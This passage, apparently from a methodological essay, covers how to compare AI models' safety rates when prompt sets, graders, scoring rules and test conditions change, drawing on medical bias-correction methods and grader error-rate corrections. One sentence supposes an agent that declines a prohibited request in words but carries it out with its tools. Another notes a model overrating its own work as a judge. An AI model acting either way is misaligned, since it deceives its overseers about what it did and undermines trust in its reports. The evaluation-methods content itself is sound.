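The adjusted failure rates are 5.5% for the earlier model and 4.0% for the new one, a ratio of 1.375, which gives an E-value of about 2.1. This means an unrecorded feature would need to be about 2.1 times as common in one prompt set as in the other, and to multiply the failure rate by about 2.1, to account for the estimated improvement. For the end of the interval closest to no difference, the E-value is only about 1.3.

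In medicine, a feature that is twice as common in one group as in another, after adjustment, is a large imbalance. When testers redesign a prompt set, they often add a new type of prompt or remove one entirely, which makes the ratio infinite. The feature then needs to multiply the failure rate only by RR itself, about 1.4, to explain the result, and multi-turn attacks multiplied it by four. An E-value of 2.1 is therefore much less reassuring here than it would be in a medical study.

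### Hidden bias in past comparisons

A tipping point shows how much bias would change the conclusion, but not how much bias to expect. *A meta-analytic framework to adjust for bias in external control studies* (Incerti, Bretscher and colleagues, 2021) uses past trials that had their own randomised controls to estimate the likely bias. It compares each trial's control group with an external one built from health records. The two groups should have had the same outcomes on average, so any systematic difference is bias that the adjustment failed to remove.

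Researchers made 14 comparisons between control patients in trials of treatments for advanced lung cancer and patients from health records. They applied each trial's entry criteria to the health records and weighted the patients by age, sex, race, smoking history and details of the disease. Even so, the trial controls survived longer on average. Their hazard ratio, which compares the rates of death at any given time, was 0.907 relative to the patients from health records (95% interval 0.819 to 1.007). A new drug compared with patients from health records would therefore tend to look better than it is.

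The correction is a subtraction on the logarithmic scale. Incerti and colleagues give the example of a new drug with a hazard ratio of 0.70 against external controls:

ln 0.70 − ln 0.907 ≈ ln 0.77

The full model gives 0.773. It also widens the interval, because the bias varied between studies more than chance would explain, with a standard deviation of 0.114 on the log scale. After the correction, the result was no longer statistically significant at the 5% level. One unusual study caused much of the variation, and without it the standard deviation fell to 0.061.

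An AI developer could do the same with past updates to its prompt sets if it had one model's results on both the old and new versions of a set. For each update, the analyst would predict the model's rate on the new version from its results on the old one, then subtract the prediction from the observed rate to estimate R. OpenAI already produces half of the data needed when it runs older models on its new prompt sets.

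Suppose that five past updates had residual differences averaging +0.5 points, with a true standard deviation of 1.5 points between updates. The estimate in the main example would fall from +1.5 to +1.0. Its standard error would rise from 0.58 to

√(0.58² + 1.5² + 1.5²/5) = 1.74 points

and the interval would run from about −2.4 to +4.4. The variation between updates accounts for most of this width, so more prompts would hardly narrow it. The developer could no longer claim that the new model is safer, which is the right conclusion here.

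In simulations, Incerti and colleagues found that as few as four reference studies gave unbiased estimates, although the intervals were too wide. More studies improved the power to detect a real effect. These results assume that the new study resembles the old ones, and they acknowledge that it isn't obvious how similar the studies must be. A developer that had always used multi-turn attacks would learn nothing from its past updates about the effect of removing them. The developer should choose its adjustment method before looking at the past results, because trying several methods and keeping the one with the smallest apparent bias would underestimate the bias.

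### A reference model as a negative control

If the earlier model is no longer available but the old prompts are, testers can run another model on both the old and new prompts, using the same version and settings each time. If they grade all the answers in the same way, any difference between this reference model's results on old and new prompts with the same labels must come from the prompts or from chance. Medical researchers use a similar check, called a negative control, in which they look for an effect where there shouldn't be one.

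The result depends on the choice of reference model. The table shows the safety rates of two possible reference models on adversarial prompts in the main example.

| | Single-turn | Multi-turn | Historical attacks (half of each) | Current attacks (all single-turn) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 88% | 76% | 82% | 88% | +6 points |
| Model B | 93% | 93% | 93% | 93% | 0 |

Testers can tell from Model A's results that the current attacks differ from the old ones in some way the labels don't capture, which is a good reason not to trust the adjusted comparison. They also know to compare the attacks themselves, and reading a few dozen old and new ones side by side would probably be enough to notice the missing conversations.

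Using the gap as a correction requires the hidden feature to affect both models equally, and the result depends on whether "equally" is measured in percentage points or log-odds. If the earlier model also gains six percentage points, its rate on the current attacks is 96% and the corrected difference is −1.5 points, which is right. If it instead gains the same amount in log-odds as model A, its rate rises only from 90% to 93.5% and the corrected difference is −0.3 points. The reference model's results don't show which scale is correct.

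Model B shows no gap because it resists long attacks as well as short ones, so its results don't rule out a three-point bias in the comparison that matters. Such differences between models occur in practice. In *Lumen-bench*, switching to Hindi affected some models greatly and others not at all. A model that almost never fails would also be a poor choice of reference model, because no prompt change could affect its results much. Two hidden changes might also cancel out for the reference model but not for the earlier one.

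Sampling error also limits the check. If model B were safe on 99% of ordinary prompts and answered all 8,000 historical and 2,000 current prompts, the estimate of R would still have a margin of error of about ±1.1 points, almost three times the tipping point.

Testers can improve the check by using several reference models that fail fairly often, preferably close relatives of the earlier model. They can use past updates to see how closely a candidate's gap has matched those of other models. This takes a lot of grading, so if the earlier model is still available, re-running it is a better use of the effort.

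The new model can also serve as the reference. Suppose model B is the new model, which is safe on 93% of the current attacks. Running it on the old prompts would show no gap, but it would allow a direct, prompt-by-prompt comparison with the earlier model's stored results. On the old attacks, the new model is three points safer than the earlier one overall, nine points safer on multi-turn attacks and three points less safe on single-turn ones. The +1.5 points from the adjusted comparison is therefore the correct difference for a set in which half the prompts are attacks and half the attacks are multi-turn. The current set contains no multi-turn attacks, so the new model is less safe on that set.

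## Changes in graders and test conditions

A reference model can reveal a change in the prompts only if testers grade all of its answers in the same way. But developers change their graders as well as their prompts. According to Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, the company refined its automated evaluations to reduce false positives and negatives, and also updated its prompts, so the results are not directly comparable with those in earlier cards. An analyst may be able to adjust for the new prompts using their recorded features, such as topic or language, but can't use these features to correct for the new graders, because they contain no information about how strict the grader was.

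### How grader errors distort a safety rate

Let s be the chance that a grader passes a safe answer, and u the chance that it passes an unsafe one. If a model's true safety rate is θ, the share of its answers that the grader marks as safe is, on average,

p = θs + (1 − θ)u

Suppose the true rate is 95%, and the developer replaces one imperfect grader with another.

| | Passes safe answers (s) | Passes unsafe answers (u) | Reported safety rate |
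|---|---|---|---|
| Old grader | 99% | 20% | 95.05% |
| New grader | 97% | 10% | 92.65% |

The reported rate falls by 2.4 points although the model and the prompts are the same. The new grader catches more unsafe answers but also rejects more safe ones. Because 95% of the answers are safe, the two-point fall in s (the share of safe answers graded safe) accounts for 1.9 points of the gap, and the ten-point fall in u (the share of unsafe answers graded safe) for only 0.5. The old grader's figure is almost right only because its two kinds of error nearly cancel when 95% of answers are safe. If the true rate were 80%, it would report 83.2%.

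An outcome regression fitted to the archive predicts the old grader's verdicts, so for prompts with features x it estimates u + (s − u)m₀(x) instead of m₀(x). Weighting doesn't correct this either, because it changes how much each old grade counts but not the grade itself. The residual difference R therefore includes the effect of the new grader, however large the archive is.

Sometimes the grading rules change rather than the grader's accuracy. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), the main safety metric checks that the model's output doesn't break OpenAI's policies. A month later, OpenAI wrote that the corresponding metric for GPT-6 Astra covered the model's "response and actions". If the earlier check looked only at text, an agent that declined a prohibited request but carried it out with its tools would have passed the old test and would fail the new one.

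A scoring rule can also affect two models differently. OpenAI adjusts scores on HealthBench, a test of health advice, for the length of the answers. The August version of GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1.2 points higher than GPT-5.5 Instant without the adjustment and 3.6 points higher with it. Someone who compared the adjusted new score with the unadjusted old one would get a difference of 4.1 points. In some tests of dangerous biological abilities, OpenAI counts refusals as successes to avoid underestimating a model. A model that refuses more often would therefore appear more capable even if its abilities hadn't changed. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary on the Astra card, argues that the few large jumps in those scores are probably artefacts of this rule.

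### Correcting for known error rates

An analyst who knows s and u can solve the formula for the true rate:

θ = (p − u) / (s − u)

For the new grader, this gives (0.9265 − 0.10) / 0.87 = 95%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to AI graders. People label a sample of answers, and the analyst estimates s and u by comparing their labels with the grader's. With n graded answers, m₁ labelled safe ones and m₀ labelled unsafe ones, the variance is approximately

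[p(1 − p)/n + θ²s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − θ)²u(1 − u)/m₀] / (s − u)²

Human labels can be expensive. At a safety rate of 95%, people would have to label about 2,000 random answers to find 100 unsafe ones. Combining these labels with 8,000 of the old grader's verdicts gives an estimate with a standard error of 0.48 points, compared with 0.49 for a plain average of the human labels, so the AI grades add almost no precision. Lee and colleagues tested seven AI judges on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers. None was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to be more precise than the human labels alone, even with unlimited AI grading, though one was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

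The correction is more attractive if a developer can reuse the labels. Lee and colleagues show that it stays valid when the true safety rate changes, as long as s and u don't, so labels from last year's evaluation could be used to correct this year's results under that condition.

But a grader may not have the same error rates for every model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the raw grades from one AI judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' results with one shared set of error rates widened that gap to 33.0 points (interval 19.4 to 49.3). The judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, with an s − u of 0.09, compared with 0.38 for Qwen. The correction divides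 by s − u, so a small value magnifies any error in the estimated rates.

Using separate error rates for each model removed the false certainty, but the interval then ran from −64 to +53 points. On mathematics questions, the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, even though the two models were almost equally accurate and the judge's s − u did not differ significantly between them. Fiedler recommends that evaluators publish a judge's error rates for each model, with confidence intervals, and weaken their claims when the rates are poor or differ between models.

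These judges were much worse than the two graders in the table, and they judged correctness, not safety. A safety grader could still treat two models differently if, for example, one refuses bluntly and the other gives partial help with warnings. If the grader passed 99% of one model's safe answers and 97% of the other's, two models with a true safety rate of 95% would appear 1.9 points apart.

Graders that miss most failures are a particular problem when failures are rare. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) corrects a reported failure rate by subtracting the false-alarm rate, then dividing by the share of failures caught minus the false-alarm rate. If a grader catches 20% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of safe answers, a reported failure rate of 1.2% corresponds to a true rate of about 1.1%, and a reported 2.0% to about 5.3%. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which examines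 AI judges of agents that handle transactions, concludes that a reported rate of zero from such a judge puts no limit on the true rate without independent human labels.

### Learning graders' error rates from past evaluations

Ruan and colleagues at Berkeley and the games company Roblox developed HERO, a method that uses past evaluations to correct for several imperfect graders at once. Earlier rounds provide ordinary graders' verdicts on many items and expert labels on a random subset of them. The current round has only the ordinary graders' verdicts.

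The first step estimates each grader's error rates from the past rounds. Since experts labelled only some items, HERO uses the expectation-maximisation algorithm. The algorithm uses the current error rates to estimate how likely each unlabelled item is to be truly positive, updates the error rates from those probabilities, and repeats until the estimates stabilise. The expert labels give it a reliable starting point and help keep it from reaching a wrong solution.

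HERO then looks for the rate that best explains the new verdicts. In terms of safety, let aᵢ be the probability of the observed verdicts on answer i if the answer is safe, and bᵢ the probability if it is unsafe. The estimate of θ maximises

Σ log[θaᵢ + (1 − θ)bᵢ]

Suppose the old grader in the table fails an answer and the new one passes it. The probability of this pair of marks is a = 0.01 × 0.97 for a safe answer and b = 0.80 × 0.10 for an unsafe one. A majority vote would be tied, but with a true safety rate of 95%, the answer has about a 70% chance of being safe. With a single grader, the method reduces to Rogan and Gladen's correction.

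The second step is the control variate discussed earlier, which modestly reduces the variance but can cause bias if the mix of prompts has changed.

Ruan and colleagues tested HERO on defects in computer-generated 3D objects. The historical data came from an older version of the generator and the current data from a newer one, both given the same 532 prompts. Three graders from a pool of ten ordinary graders marked each object, and experts labelled a random 10% of the objects. The estimates and biases imply a true defect rate of about 24%. The table gives averages over 100 resamples, in percentage points.

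| Method | Estimated defect rate | Bias | Standard deviation | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 11.0 | 13.0 | 1.9 | 13.1 |
| Error rates from the expert-labelled items only | 6.9 | 17.1 | 12.1 | 20.9 |
| HERO, first step | 30.2 | 6.2 | 7.0 | 9.3 |
| HERO, both steps | 28.8 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 8.0 |

Majority vote missed more than half of the defects, yet its estimates varied so little that they would have looked reliable. HERO had much less bias but more than three times the standard deviation. The second row shows why HERO needs the unlabelled history as well as the expert labels. There were only about 53 expert-labelled objects, each marked by three graders, so a typical grader had marked about 16 of them, too few to estimate that grader's two error rates. HERO's remaining error of 8 points would be far too large for a developer comparing models that differ by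 1.5 points.

The second test concerned safety. A 3D generator produced objects from 2,046 prompts, and between four and seven of 11 ordinary graders marked each object. The historical data covered one type of policy violation and the current data another, so the graders' error rates had to carry over from one type to the other. HERO again had less bias and less total error than the alternatives, although experts had labelled 80% of the objects, far more than most developers could afford.

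HERO assumes that each grader's error rates are the same in both periods and that graders make their mistakes independently, given the true label. AI graders may share blind spots, which would violate the second assumption and make their agreement weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent.

### Calibrating a cheap grader

Many AI graders give a score instead of a verdict. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, convert such scores into estimates of a trusted label. They collect trusted labels for a small random share of the answers and fit a curve, f, that predicts the label from the score. The curve can never fall as the score rises. A variant also includes the length of the answer, because AI judges often favour long ones. The estimate for n answers, m of them labelled, is

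(1/n) Σ f(Sᵢ) + (1/m) Σ [Yⱼ − f₋ⱼ(Sⱼ)]

where S is the score, Y is the trusted label, and f₋ⱼ is a curve fitted without answer j or others in its group. The second sum corrects the curve's average error, as in augmentation.

The study used 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena and five configurations of Meta's Llama models: a base model, the same model with a different random seed, a larger model, the base model with another system prompt, and one told to be unhelpful. GPT-4.1 nano supplied the cheap scores, and GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much, supplied the trusted labels. Across all settings, calibration with answer length raised the share of pairs ranked correctly from 90.9% to 94.4%. With the full set of prompts and trusted labels for 5% of answers, it reached 99% at a fourteenth of the cost of labelling everything.

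The gain was larger for the scores themselves. With the unhelpful configuration excluded, calibration cut the typical error from 0.083 to 0.023 on a scale from 0 to 1. Nominal 95% intervals around the raw scores never contained the true value, while a bootstrap that refitted the curve each time raised coverage to about 95%. These results measure agreement with GPT-5 about quality, not agreement with people about safety.

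A curve fitted to predict trusted labels from the scores of one model's answers may be wrong for another model, even on identical prompts. Landesberg and Narayan fitted a curve to the base model and checked its average error, Y − f(S), on each of the others. Three passed, but the average error for the unhelpful model was −0.31, so the curve's predictions for it were far too high. In a separate coding test, GPT-4o mini overrated its own work by 0.065. The relationship between scores and labels can also change over time, so Landesberg and Narayan recommend checking each new model or period with 50 to 200 trusted labels.

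A check of that size would catch an error of 0.31 but could easily miss the smaller errors that matter in safety comparisons. With the old grader from the table and 200 labels, the average error would have a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points.

A calibration curve also depends on the share of safe answers in the data used to fit it. Suppose 97.2% of the archive's answers are truly safe. In the archive, answers that the old grader passes are safe 99.4% of the time, and answers that it fails are safe 30% of the time. If the true rate on a harder set is 80%, applying those two figures gives an estimate of 87.8%, because a pass is weaker evidence of safety when more answers are unsafe. Rogan and Gladen's formula gives 80%, since it relies only on s and u.

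Landesberg and Narayan found the same trade-off in 9,999 pairs of Arena answers. When the calibration data matched the test data, their method's intervals were about one-ninth as wide as those from the error-rate correction. When they changed the share of positive labels in the calibration set from about half to 30% or 70%, their method was off by 0.14, while the correction's bias stayed below 0.007.

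### When the earlier model is no longer the same

Even with a perfect grader, two models' results aren't comparable if testers ran the models under different conditions. A system prompt can have a larger effect than a new generation of models. In Lumen-bench, harmful actions were about five times as common with a neutral system prompt as with an ethical one. A filter that blocks four-fifths of unsafe answers would raise a model's safety rate from 95% to 99%. OpenAI runs most of its safety tests without filters, but it tested Astra's behaviour towards users under 18 with the protections for that age group switched on.

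Developers also choose how long a model reasons before answering. OpenAI tested the August version of GPT-5.6 for safety at its lowest reasoning setting and for dangerous capabilities at its highest. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* instead plots performance across reasoning settings, which makes a more useful control because an analyst can find the result for the setting used in the new test.

Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) quotes a disclaimer from Astra's launch that scores are "the maximum at any effort". A maximum is a biased control even if the effort setting doesn't affect the true rate. If five settings have the same true rate and each result has a standard error of 0.5 points, the highest of the five results will average about 0.6 points above that rate.

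The model itself can change while keeping the same name. In August 2026, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users a new GPT-5.6 Sol, while its coding tool Codex kept the July version under the same name. A stored result labelled only "GPT-5.6 Sol" could come from either version. Published figures can also be wrong. OpenAI revised Astra's HealthBench results 19 days after publishing them because it had misconfigured the test, so a control taken from the first version is wrong.

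If every historical answer came from one system prompt and every current answer from another, the archive contains no information about how the earlier model behaves under the new prompt. Adding the test conditions to the outcome regression therefore doesn't correct for the change in prompt.

Reweighting the stored answers is no substitute for collecting new ones. Landesberg and Narayan tried to predict the scores of their other configurations by giving more weight to the base model's answers that each configuration was likely to write. For the same model with a different system prompt, the effective sample size was 0.6% of the original. Smoothing the weights raised it to 95%, but the method still ranked only 47% of pairs correctly across the five configurations, slightly worse than guessing. A high effective sample size therefore doesn't prove that a weighted archive is a good control. The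 base model had rarely written the kinds of answer typical of the other configurations, and reweighting can't add missing answers. The probabilities used to compute the weights were also unreliable. For an identical model with a different seed, the raw effective sample size should have been close to 100% but was 26%.

### Regrading stored answers

A developer who kept the earlier model's answers can avoid most of the problem with graders by regrading them all with the current grader. This doesn't require access to the earlier model, and it holds both models to the current policy. Human labels on the stored answers remain useful as long as the policy hasn't changed. Fiedler notes that guides for practitioners already recommend running a new AI judge on the same human-labelled answers as the old one.

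If the graders are expensive specialists, they can regrade a random sample of the old answers, and the analyst can add the average change to the old rate. If the two graders in the table make mistakes independently of each other, regrading 1,000 answers would estimate the 2.4-point change with a standard error of about 0.7 points. An AI grader can usually regrade the whole archive cheaply, which avoids this extra uncertainty.

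Regrading doesn't make the grader accurate. If the new grader has the same error rates for both models, it shrinks a true difference of 1.5 points to 1.3, because s − u is 0.87. If its error rates differ between the models, the comparison can still be biased, so people should label some answers from each model to check. The developer should also avoid using the new model as the grader, in case it overrates its own answers.

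The archive must also contain everything the current grader checks, which may now include an agent's actions or the whole conversation rather than only a final message or a single reply. Even after regrading, the answers still come from the old prompts, settings and model version.

If the earlier model is still available, testers can separate these causes by changing one thing at a time, as in this hypothetical example.

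| Prompts | Earlier model's answers | Grader | Reported safety rate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical | Stored | Old | 97.2% | |
| Historical | Stored | New | 95.0% | −2.2 |
| Historical | Fresh | New | 95.8% | +0.8 |
| Current | Fresh | New | 93.1% | −2.7 |

Apart from chance, the first change comes from the grader, the second from the model's version or settings, and the third from the prompts. If the new model scores 94.0% on the current prompts, it appears 3.2 points less safe than the earlier model did in the original stored result, but it scores 0.9 points higher than the earlier model under the same conditions. A developer without access to the earlier model can fill in only the first two rows. The analyst should then adjust the 95.0% for the change in prompts and treat any change in settings as a possible bias that the adjustment can't remove.
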